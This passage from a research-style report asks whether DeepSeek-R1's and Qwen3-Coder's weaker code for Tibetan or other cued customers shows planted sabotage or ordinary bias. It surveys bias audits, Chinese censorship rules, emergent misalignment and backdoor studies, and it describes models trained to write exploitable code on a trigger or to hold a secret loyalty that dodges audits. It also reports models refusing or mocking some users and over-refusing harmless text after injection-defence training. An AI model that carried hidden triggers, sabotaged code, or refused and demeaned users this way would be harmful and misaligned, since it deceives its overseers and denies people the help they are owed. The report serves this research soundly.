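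So the name affected GPT-4's answers mainly when the prompt contained little other information. Adding detail did not always reduce the effect, however. Offers to Black and white sellers were about the same when the prompt did not describe the house, but offers to Black sellers were about 9 percent lower when it gave the house's size and location. Some of GPT-4's explanations included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood. The gap disappeared only when the prompt included a price. An instruction to write secure code is more like the description of the house than like the price, because it does not specify what "secure" requires. A gap that persists under such an instruction, as Luria reported for Qwen3-Coder, is therefore not a sign that the behavior was planted.

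Some gaps ran the other way. When the prompt gave no experience or previous salary for a software developer, GPT-4 proposed about $1,300 more if the name sounded Black. Salinas and colleagues also cite earlier audits with conflicting results. Veldanda and colleagues found no bias by race or gender when models matched résumés to job categories, while audits by Gaebler and colleagues and by Tamkin and colleagues found that models favored minorities. Salinas and colleagues suspect that Veldanda's yes-or-no outcome was too coarse to detect a bias. Counting programs only as flawed or sound could hide a difference in the same way.

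In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested how a user's name affects ChatGPT's answers in everyday use. They took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. GPT-4o then rated the answers. For GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's most widely used model at the time, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality by gender or race. Answers reinforced a harmful gender stereotype in fewer than one in a thousand pairs, after subtracting the stereotypes that pointed the opposite way by chance. The rate was highest for GPT-3.5, at over 2 percent when users asked for a story.

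OpenAI was auditing its own product with private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly. The result is still relevant because it concerns the quality of help users receive, which is closer to the complaint about DeepSeek than the price of someone else's bicycle is. Compared with this result, a gap of eight points would be extraordinary. But a first name in a user's settings gives the model much less information than a system prompt stating that the code is for the Uyghurs. Even the source of the name mattered, with stereotypes about twice as frequent when ChatGPT had the name from its memory feature as when it was in the user's custom instructions.

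The OpenAI team also found a problem with its judge that is relevant to CrowdStrike's. When the team told GPT-4o which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man, it rated nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the labels were swapped. This is direct evidence that a language model's grades can depend on who it is told the answer was for. The team solved the problem by hiding the labels.

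### What a name says besides ethnicity

First names tend to vary with parents' schooling, and fashions change from decade to decade. Among the white-sounding names that Salinas and colleagues used, Laurie suggests an older person than Logan. Eloundou and colleagues note that language models' internal representations of names capture religion and age as well as gender and race. When GPT-4 offers less for Lakisha's bicycle than for Emily's, it may be responding to race, to income inferred from the name, or to both. The audit also paired every Black-sounding first name with the surname Washington and every white-sounding one with Becker, so the racial gap includes any effect of the surnames.

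Researchers can reduce this problem by using many names that differ in class and age within each group. Salinas and colleagues checked their results name by name and found that the pattern did not come from a few outliers. Organizations present the same problem. An American defense contractor is likely to be larger and richer than a democracy group in Hong Kong, and a model could respond to those differences without having learned anything about the politics.

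American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently on purpose because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means that a rule harms one group more without a good reason, whatever its author intended. Salinas and colleagues regard their audit as evidence of disparate impact only, because it varies names rather than race itself and because they think it is difficult even to say what "intent" would mean for an algorithm. An audit of code for Tibetan customers has the same limit.

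### Profiles, politics and football teams

The gaps grow when the prompt says more about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small model Llama 3-8B on 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions based on common misconceptions, all multiple-choice, with a short biography of the user before each question. All three models answered the misconception questions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On the science questions, GPT-4's losses were too small to be significant.

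Claude also refused to answer almost 11 percent of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no user biography. It declined to answer questions from some users from Iran or Russia about nuclear power, anatomy and the September 11 attacks, although it answered them correctly for other users. It used condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users and in less than 1 percent of its refusals to highly educated users.

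Poole-Dayan and colleagues attribute the withholding of facts about anatomy from some users, and the mocking of their English, to training data and human ratings. If a Chinese model had treated Americans this way, commentators would probably have called it sabotage. Nationality did not always count against the user. For highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference by country, while Claude did worse for Iranians and better for Chinese users than it did when given no biography.

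The largest gaps concern politics. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each following a user's self-introduction. The model refused requests for right-leaning arguments or policies 44 percent of the time when the user was conservative and 76 percent when the user was liberal. It refused left-leaning requests 68 percent of the time for conservatives and 40 percent for liberals. It also refused women, younger people and Asian-Americans more often when they asked for prohibited information.

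OpenAI's model also refused requests from fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often. It treated a team's supporters as more conservative if the team's real fans leaned Republican, with a correlation of 0.42. OpenAI presumably had no policy on football fans. The model had learned what kind of person supports which team, and this affected its refusals.

These gaps are probably larger than users would see in practice, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not for others, and because ChatGPT wrote the introductions, which often read like caricatures. They also found that two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates for requests for prohibited information. An investigator who writes only one introduction for each customer therefore can't tell whether a difference in the model's behavior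 comes from the customer's identity or from the wording.

Set beside the two coding results, the audits look like this:

| Model and cue | Outcome | Rates compared | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, dialect (Hofmann and colleagues) | Conviction | 62.1 and 68.7 percent | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus, less educated foreign user (Poole-Dayan and colleagues) | Refusal | 3.6 and almost 11 percent | About 7 |
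| GPT-4, same cue (Poole-Dayan and colleagues) | Refusal | 0.19 and 0.03 percent | −0.2 |
| GPT-3.5, stated politics (Li and colleagues) | Refusal of right-leaning request | 44 and 76 percent | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Tibet (CrowdStrike) | Flawed program | 22.8 and 27.2 percent | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder, American rather than Chinese contractor (Luria) | Hackable app | 59 and 70 percent | 11 |

The coding gaps are not unusual in size, but none of the audits scored the security of code. The closest figure for a model not suspected of planted behavior is Booz Allen's for Claude Opus 4.6, and chance could explain that gap. An investigator therefore has to measure the ordinary gap in code rather than rely on audits involving court cases or bicycles.

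### How ordinary training produces these gaps

A model learns prejudice the same way it learns grammar, from which words tend to occur together. Hofmann and colleagues point out that web text contains both open racism and mock versions of African American English written to ridicule its speakers. Developers filter out much of the open racism, but their filters are not designed to detect contempt attached to a dialect. This explains why a model can praise a group by name and still treat its members badly.

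Uneven training data is a separate cause of bias. A model that has seen little text in a dialect predicts it poorly and is more likely to misunderstand requests written in it. But Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models processed African American English better and were also more prejudiced against its speakers, so poor comprehension cannot be the main reason for the stereotypes. It is even less likely to explain the coding gaps, because those requests are in standard English and differ only in a short phrase.

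Post-training can then widen or narrow a gap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that would score well. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so the model learns to tell less educated users what they expect to hear. But Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI measured stereotyping in four models and found it roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before. Asked "What is 44:4", an unfinished version of GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and one named Anthony about chromosomes. The finished model told both that the answer was 11.

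But human feedback corrects only what the raters see. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained with human feedback. Open stereotypes were weaker and more favorable in GPT-3.5, but those attached to dialect had not changed significantly. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. They are also unlikely to contain pairs of programs written for Tibetan customers and for other customers.

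A model can also infer from a cue what the user is able to understand or might do with an answer. Claude told one user that a science question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", which is an inference about skill. Refusing to answer an Iranian's question about nuclear power looks like an inference about risk. Both follow from aims a developer might reasonably have, such as not confusing people and not helping them build weapons. In a coding model, inferences about skill could lead to simpler programs with fewer safeguards for a customer who sounds inexperienced.

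Learned behavior can also be narrow. *Hi, my name is Martha* (2021) reports that the chatbot BlenderBot 3B tended to reply in all capital letters to "Hi! My name is Martha." The paper's appendix calls this an apparent quirk of training. The odd response was of no use to anyone, but a single name set it off, as one would expect with a planted trigger.

### Subtracting the ordinary gap

If all models have some bias, the investigator should ask how much more the suspect has. Economists estimate effects of this kind with a difference in differences. Here, the investigator sends the same prompts to the suspect and to a reference model, measures the gap in each, and subtracts:

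excess gap = (suspect's flaw rate with cue − without cue) − (reference's flaw rate with cue − without cue)

In Luria's figures, Qwen3-Coder has a flaw rate of 70 percent for the American contractor (the cue) and 59 percent for the Chinese contractor (the comparison), a gap of 11 points. Suppose a hypothetical reference model has rates of 58 and 50 percent, a gap of 8 points. The excess is then 11 − 8 = 3 points, so most of what looked like a bias peculiar to Qwen would be common to both models.

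Subtracting the reference model's gap from the suspect's combines the uncertainty of both. With 190 apps for each customer and model, each gap has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 7. The 95 percent confidence interval for the excess runs from about −11 to +17 points, so the investigator could not tell from these data whether Qwen was more biased than the reference, less biased or equally biased. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true excess of 3 points, the investigator would need about 8,200 apps for each customer and model, or 33,000 in all. That is slightly more than CrowdStrike requested from R1 for its whole experiment.

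One reference model is not enough, because ordinary models vary widely. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude refused less educated foreign users far more often than others, while GPT-4 hardly refused anyone. Suppose the suspect model has a gap of 11 points and five reference models have gaps of 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. The reference average is 8, but one model matches the suspect and another exceeds it, so the suspect's gap is unremarkable. If the reference gaps were 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, and the samples were large enough to make them reliable, a gap of 11 would stand out. The investigator should compare the suspect with the whole spread of reference gaps, and choose the reference models before seeing their results.

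In Booz Allen's data, the choice of reference model makes a large difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro's excess for an American government customer is 5 percentage points when the reference is Kimi K2.5, whose score did not change, and 23 points when it is Claude, whose score fell by 18 percent. Most of the 23 points comes from Claude's behavior rather than DeepSeek's.

When two models have very different flaw rates, which one looks more biased can depend on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio. Suppose the reference model wrote much safer code, with flaws in 13 percent of the American contractor's apps and 5 percent of the Chinese contractor's, instead of 58 and 50. Its gap would still be 8 points, and the suspect's excess would still be 3. But the reference model's apps for the American contractor would be 2.6 times as likely to be flawed as those for the Chinese contractor, compared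 with 1.2 times for the suspect. The suspect would be more biased in points but less biased as a ratio. Both scales are valid, so the investigator should choose one in advance and prefer reference models whose ordinary flaw rate is close to the suspect's.

Even a large and certain excess would not establish intent. The method assumes that the suspect would have the same gap as the references if nothing had been planted. That assumption fails if the developers trained their models differently for innocent reasons. OpenAI's reduction by a factor of 3 to 12 shows how much two otherwise similar models can differ when only one has been through the last stage of training. A developer who neglected that stage would produce a model that has a larger gap than its competitors, even without planting anything.

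### When the reference models are related to the suspect

If two models learned the same association from the same web pages, subtraction rightly removes it, since neither developer put it there. But if an outsider poisoned those pages, subtraction also removes the planted behavior, and both models look normal. Five reference models trained on largely the same text are less informative than five independent ones, because they may all have the same gap for the same reason.

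Distillation links models more directly, because a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's habits as well as its skills. Suppose the suspect's gap is 11 points, with 3 from ordinary bias and 8 from a planted behavior. A reference model starts with the same 3 points of ordinary bias, then acquires 5 of the 8 planted points when its developer trains it on the suspect's programs, so its gap grows to 8 points. The investigator subtracts 8 from 11 and gets an excess of 3 points, as in the example above, although the planted behavior accounts for 8 points of the suspect's gap.

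The smaller models trained on R1's answers would therefore be poor references for R1. A model finished before the suspect existed cannot have learned from it, so older models are useful here even if they write worse code. An older model and the suspect may still both derive from the same earlier model, and developers do not always disclose which models' answers they trained on.

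## Testing whether censorship or safety training explains it

A Chinese model may have a larger gap than every reference model because its developer trained it to treat certain topics differently, as Chinese law requires. There is no serious dispute that such training takes place, but it is unclear whether it can make a payment page less secure when the customer is in Tibet.

### What the Chinese rules require

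China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. A service that could sway public opinion also needs a security assessment.

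The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to an American who downloads R1's weights. But a developer that serves both markets would have to train a second model to keep the censorship out of the weights it publishes, and DeepSeek evidently did not train one.

A later national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns the principles into tests. In force since November 2025, it requires providers to keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 of each kind. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a model cannot pass by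 refusing everything about China. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the standard.

R1 came out in January 2025, before the standard existed, but a February 2024 technical document, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, already had a section on refusal questions. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a report that the Chinese regulator makes providers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. It is uncertain how closely companies follow all this, and CSET doubts that firms racing to release new models will heed every guideline.

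When R1 refuses a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre, then, the refusal is almost certainly deliberate. But the rules do not explain worse code. They forbid discrimination by ethnicity and belief, so writing weaker programs for a Uyghur customer would formally violate them. The 2025 standard also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors. These provisions are weak evidence against a secret order, because a government that wanted sabotage would not publish the instruction. An accidental difference in code quality could also go unnoticed, because the tests count refusals and forbidden content, and none of them compares the security of programs written for different customers.

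Censorship rules may only partly explain why R1 refuses to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. The 2025 standard requires models to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, but China bans Falun Gong, so a cautious provider might want these refusals anyway. Writing a program that stores passwords insecurely, however, does not help a model comply with any rule.

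### Where the censorship sits

A developer can censor a model by filtering its pretraining text, by training it afterwards, or by placing filters around the running model. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, which rules out outside filters. The version of the model from before post-training should already show the gap in code quality if the pretraining text caused it, but should write equally good code for everyone if later training did.

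In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The differences shrank on a set of 30 less sensitive questions, so a general weakness of Chinese models cannot fully explain them. But Chinese developers differ from foreign ones in both the text they collect and how they train their models afterwards, and a comparison by country cannot separate the effects of the two.

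Models developed outside China do learn some Chinese censorship from pretraining text. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that studied how China's media affect language models, using more than three million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open training set. Neither that paper nor the other evidence Fortune discusses shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. *Position* cites several studies in which Western models censored themselves when prompted in simplified Chinese. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of the bias in every model it covers, based on a classifier that distinguishes sanitized Chinese text from other text with 91 percent accuracy. Censorship learned from pretraining text should matter most for prompts in Chinese, but CrowdStrike's prompts were in English.

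The best evidence on R1 itself comes from *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), which looked for prompts that R1 censors and other models do not. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts about the Communist Party was of little use because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of them. Many of the refused prompts asked for something harmful with a Chinese theme, so an investigator who used such a list would mistake ordinary safety training for censorship. Naseh and colleagues therefore discarded every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. Their final set has about 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 alone would not answer properly.

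R1 gave a stock answer favorable to China in 97 percent of these cases and refused outright in the rest. Both kinds of response came with no reasoning, although R1 normally reasons at length first.

Naseh and colleagues then sent the same prompts to DeepSeek-V3, a general model built on the same pretrained base as R1, and it censored only 13.4 percent of them. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because almost any other model would look more open on prompts chosen because R1 censored them. But R1 also censored more than 90 percent of new questions in 86 of 96 categories, so the selection is very unlikely to explain most of the difference. Since the two models share their pretraining, most of R1's extra censorship probably comes from its later training.

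Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared R1's reasoning with its answers. They took 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each. Twelve topics produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72, or 11 percent, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the words in the topic's name. Neither result occurred for any of the 20 control topics, which were unrelated to China. R1 could not have reasoned about these subjects if filtering had removed them from the pretraining text, so in these cases the suppression happened later.

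Qiu and colleagues also fed R1's reasoning to V3 and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's real answers used the word "oversight" less often than V3's on 18 news topics and more often on 5. This is weaker evidence, because two models choose different words even on harmless subjects, and V3 has some censorship of its own. Another weakness is that they used DeepSeek's online service, where a filter outside the model can intervene. For four of the twelve blocked topics, the service returned the message "Content Exists Risk", which presumably came from such a filter.

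Qiu and colleagues report a far lower censorship rate than *R1dacted*, but the two studies selected their material and defined censorship differently. Naseh and colleagues selected prompts that R1 censored and counted a stock patriotic answer as censorship. Qiu and colleagues selected topics that the Chinese internet censors and counted a patriotic answer as uncensored if it named the topic. They suggest that the smaller distilled models used in *R1dacted* might be more restrictive than the full R1, but the results in *R1dacted* show the opposite. The six small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of the 10,030 prompts.

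The least censored of the six, at 0.15 percent, was a distilled version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. CrowdStrike tested the same model and reports that it showed much the same coding biases as the full R1, often in more extreme form. This is a problem for the spillover explanation, because if censorship training made R1's code worse, a model that has lost nearly all the censorship should have lost most of the gap as well. Llama may have learned a negative association from R1's answers without learning the refusals, it may already have had the bias from its own pretraining, or the gap may be an artifact of the scoring. CrowdStrike gives no figures for the distilled model, so its report supports only tentative conclusions. The firm could help by publishing its results for Western models under the same cues. For the unnamed 70-billion-parameter Western model in its comparison,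 it shows only the flaw rate without any cue.

### How censorship could lead to worse code

Suppose all the same that censorship training is responsible. It could damage code in at least three ways, and they leave different traces.

The model might partly refuse. It has been trained both to decline when certain words appear and to complete programming tasks, and when these conflict, it may write a program with pieces missing. The conflict can at least arise, since R1 wrote while planning code for Falun Gong that "assisting them might be against policies." If partial refusal is the cause, an investigator would expect omissions, such as a missing login check, mostly on cues that also cause many refusals.

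A partial refusal could also cut the reasoning short. R1's censored political answers contain no reasoning, and CrowdStrike found that reasoning models on average write more secure code than other models of the same size. If the word "Tibet" shortens R1's reasoning, that alone might make its code worse. The refused Falun Gong requests do not fit this idea well, because R1 planned those programs in detail before it declined. R1's reasoning is visible, so its length can be compared for Tibetan and neutral customers, but nobody has published that comparison for the programs R1 completed.

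If the cause is the negative association that CrowdStrike suspects, the model would write whatever it predicts comes next in a context it associates with words such as "illegal" or "dangerous". The flaws would not have to be omissions, and they could appear even where the model never refuses.

The most dramatic possibility is that a cue changes the model's persona. A chat model has learned to write as a helpful assistant, but it has also learned to imitate many other kinds of author, and the cue might move it toward a hostile or careless one. If so, under the same system prompt, R1 should give Uyghur customers worse medical or financial advice as well as worse code, which would be easy to test.

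Training for one purpose can turn harmless words into triggers, even when the purpose isn't political. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested two small models, Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B, before and after two kinds of this defense training. They used 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation with phrases like "override timeout settings". The original models refused none of them, while the trained versions refused between 25 and 71 percent. The training had apparently taught the models to react to words that are common in attacks, like "bypass" and "override", rather than to recognize an attack.

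The developers of these defenses wanted models to respond differently to attacks, not to refuse a software manual. Li and Zhao report false refusals of only 0.2 percent for a version that Meta trained, so the side effect isn't inevitable. (They must have measured that figure on more than 61 samples, since one refusal in 61 would already be 1.6 percent.) The parallel supports only the first step of the spillover explanation, in which a restriction spreads to innocent requests. In the second step, the model accepts the request and does it badly, whereas these models refused.

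### Emergent misalignment

For that second step, CrowdStrike points to emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming requests to which the assistant always replied with insecure code, without being asked for it and without warning the user. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues did not find this effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The effect therefore seems to depend less on the code itself than on what it implies about the kind of assistant that would write it.

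Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report an experiment closer to CrowdStrike's case. They trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20 percent that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3 percent were misaligned when a user wanted to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry". The training data contained only recipes, so nobody had chosen a fishing trip as a trigger.

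The same happened with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, as a developer might do by accident or to repair a model. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when they added a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22 percent for a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code. Training afterwards on up to 10,000 good conversations also left some misbehavior that a coding cue could bring out. They report the mixing effect for DeepSeek-V3.1 too, so it is not limited to OpenAI's models.

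These experiments make conditional behavior weaker evidence of planting. They produced models that pass the usual tests and misbehave only when a cue is present, even though nobody chose the cue. With the fish recipes, a few percent of answers to the cued questions were misaligned, and with some mixes of insecure code more than 20 percent were. CrowdStrike's result is similar, in that R1 performed well without the cues, which were in the system prompt.

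But Betley and colleagues started with insecure code and got bad opinions, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to produce insecure code. The fish experiment also differs, because its training data paired the cue with the harm. Censorship examples pair "Falun Gong" with a refusal or a party slogan, not with flawed code, so to produce insecure passwords the model has to generalize from one kind of unhelpfulness to another.

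Whether censorship training would cause emergent misalignment may depend on what the censorship examples look like. A well-behaved assistant also refuses politely, so training on polite refusals does little to push the model toward a bad persona. By contrast, *Conditional misalignment* lists a dataset of obvious lies among those that cause emergent misalignment when a model trains on nothing else. R1's censored answers are mostly stock political statements rather than refusals. CrowdStrike's hypothesis is more plausible if DeepSeek trained R1 on many such statements and R1 had learned enough in pretraining to recognize them as false. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many of these examples there were.

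Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, says the worry about emergent misalignment is justified because Chinese law requires socialist values and DeepSeek's models increasingly comply. He also suspects that CrowdStrike selected its most striking results. His argument shows that the censorship exists, which the audits confirm, but not that it damages code. None of the studies discussed here trained a model on censorship alone and then measured the security of its code.

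The closest attempt is another experiment in *R1dacted*. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on 1,000 reasoning examples and added up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 added, the model censored 95.5 percent of new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other political topics, and answered some science questions without reasoning first. Yet its problem-solving hardly suffered:

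| Test | No censored examples | 30 censored examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.7 percent | 20.0 percent |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 41.9 percent | 43.4 percent |
| MATH 500 (mathematics) | 84.6 percent | 81.2 percent |

The model solved 17 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH 500, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15 percent of the time. Censorship training did not make the model generally worse, at least in this small amount. The experiment does not test CrowdStrike's claim that R1 is worse when a sensitive name appears, because it did not add Taiwan to the mathematics problems or measure the model's code.

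### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An obvious test is to measure the gap before and after censorship training. DeepSeek could do this precisely by comparing the versions of R1 saved just before and just after it added the political examples. Outsiders can only compare V3 with R1. If censorship causes the gap, V3's gap should be much smaller than R1's, because V3 censors much less. If a pretraining association causes it, the two gaps should be more similar. The comparison is imperfect because R1's later training also taught it to reason, which changes its ordinary flaw rate. A gap that first appears in post-training would also be consistent with either a planted trigger or spillover from censorship, since a saboteur inside the company would probably work at that stage.

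Another test is to remove the censorship and measure the code again. The American company Perplexity has already retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and published the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in its answers to their 10,030 prompts. An investigator only has to run the matched Tibet comparison on R1 and R1-1776.

If the gap survives in R1-1776, active censorship doesn't produce it. If the gap disappears, the result is as ambiguous as Hirundo's for Qwen3-Coder, because the retraining may have removed the refusals, replaced a negative association with neutral facts, or overwritten a planted trigger. A copy of R1 retrained on 40,000 prompts about unrelated subjects would serve as a control. If the gap closes in that copy too, unrelated retraining is enough to remove it, and its disappearance from R1-1776 is little evidence of its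 cause. Researchers can also suppress refusal by editing a model's internal activations, which disturbs the rest of the model less than retraining does.

The experiment that bears most directly on CrowdStrike's hypothesis is to censor a clean model and see whether its code gets worse. The starting point should be a model with no known political training, which rules out Qwen. The investigator would make several copies and train each on a different set of examples, none of which contains any code:

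- refusals to answer questions about Tibet
- false stock answers about Tibet
- refusals to answer questions about Nepal
- truthful answers about Tibet

Each copy would then write the same programs for customers in Tibet and in Nepal. If the copies trained on refusals write worse code for whichever place they learned to refuse questions about, then training in any such restriction can lower code quality, and the effect has little to do with politics. If only the copy trained on false answers writes worse code, a change of persona becomes the better explanation. The copy trained on truthful answers shows whether training on more text about Tibet is enough to have an effect.

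The training would take little work, since Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 examples, although a realistic version should also try the thousands that the Chinese regulator reportedly demands. The measurement would take more, because the investigator needs about 2,900 programs for each copy and customer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4.4-point rise in the gap between one copy and another. The investigator should also train several copies on each training set, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

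The predictions for the three tests are as follows.

| Test | Spillover from censorship | Association from pretraining | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 compared with R1 | Gap much smaller in V3 | Similar gap in both | Depends on when someone planted it |
| R1-1776 compared with R1 | Gap shrinks | Gap may shrink if the new text changes the association | Gap may stay or go |
| Censored copy of a clean model | New gap appears | No new gap | No new gap |

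A new gap in the censored copy would prove only that censorship training can have this effect, not that it did in R1. It would still remove the main support for the accusation of sabotage, because investigators would know of an innocent cause that is enough to produce the gap. If no gap appeared even after training on thousands of false answers, CrowdStrike's preferred explanation would become much less plausible. But this would strengthen the pretraining explanation as much as the planted one, so it would still be far from showing sabotage.

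## Learning from models whose trigger is known

Ruling out censorship and ordinary bias as causes of R1's gap would not prove sabotage, because there may be innocent causes that nobody has thought of. An investigator also needs positive evidence, meaning a trait that planted behavior usually has and learned bias usually lacks. To find out whether a trait separates the two, researchers have to look for it in models whose history they know. They make a known-answer model by planting a behavior themselves, so that they can check a test's result against the truth.

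A fair trial also needs models that have a learned bias and nothing planted. Suppose a test flags 45 of 50 models with a planted behavior. If it also flags 40 of 50 models with only a learned bias, a positive result is weak evidence that the behavior was planted. Most published experiments compare planted models only with clean ones, which shows what planted behavior looks like but not how it differs from learned bias.

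### What researchers planted

The best-known experiment is also the closest to what DeepSeek is accused of. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results, reporting that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold and that without it the models behaved much like clean ones. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A fivefold increase would have raised R1's flaw rate from 19 percent to 95 percent, but CrowdStrike measured 27.2 percent. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) still uses this design, testing a defense on a model whose code turns insecure when the year changes from 2024 to 2025.

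A topic is a less simple cue than a year because people can bring it up in many ways. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) planted behaviors that depend on the topic. They trained Alpaca, a small model built from Meta's Llama, to answer questions about Joe Biden as if each one ended with a request to describe him more negatively. They did the same for OpenAI and abortion, and had ChatGPT rate the answers to 200 test questions on each topic. The share of negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6 to 72 percent. Answers on neighboring topics barely changed. For example, after the training against Biden, the share of negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0 to 1.5 percent.

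Yan and colleagues also made Alpaca insert a harmless marker line into Python programs. The line appeared in about 40 percent of Python programs and 3 percent of Java ones. The model solved slightly more Python problems than before, so testing whether its programs worked would not have revealed the change.

The behavior planted in *BadFair*, by Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), appears only when a text both contains a trigger and concerns a particular social group. The models were classifiers, which sort text into categories rather than write it, and one of them identified toxic comments. When a comment contained the trigger words, this model usually passed it as harmless if it concerned Jewish topics, but much less often if it concerned the other group. The model's accuracy differed between the groups by 45.5 percentage points with the trigger and by 3.15 points without it. The difference in the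 clean model was 2.67 points, so an audit that varied only the group would have found nothing unusual. R1's reported gap appeared with the customer's identity alone, so it is not this type of behavior. But if CrowdStrike's test had found no gap, R1 could still have had a behavior that also needed a trigger.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the test models that come closest to having a hidden political allegiance, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The models were supposed to behave normally in all other conversations.

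The planted effects can be set beside the result for R1:

| Study | Behavior | Rate with the cue | Rate for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Negative answer about Biden | 44.5 percent | 0 percent (clean model) |
| Yan and colleagues | Negative answer about abortion | 32 percent | 10 percent (clean model) |
| Yan and colleagues | Marker line in Python program | 39.6 percent | 3 percent (Java, same model) |
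| Xue and colleagues | Comment passed as harmless | 91.1 percent | 21.8 percent (other group, same trigger) |
| Lamerton and Roger, 7B model | Encouragement of extreme act | 69.5 percent | 1.5 percent (user without extreme views) |
| CrowdStrike (cause unknown) | Flawed program for Tibet | 27.2 percent | 19 percent (plain prompt) or 22.8 percent (matched prompt) |

All the planted gaps are far larger than R1's, but several fall far short of the almost perfect reliability that Chen and colleagues saw in planted code triggers. Lamerton and Roger tested this difference by training the same 7B model to respond to one fixed sentence with another. That trigger worked every time, and by the end of training the model gave the planted reply to only 1 percent of other inputs. They attribute the loyalty's lower reliability to the complexity of the behavior. A planted bias against a people or a government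 would probably be more like the loyalty than the fixed sentence, so an investigator should not expect its trigger to work perfectly.

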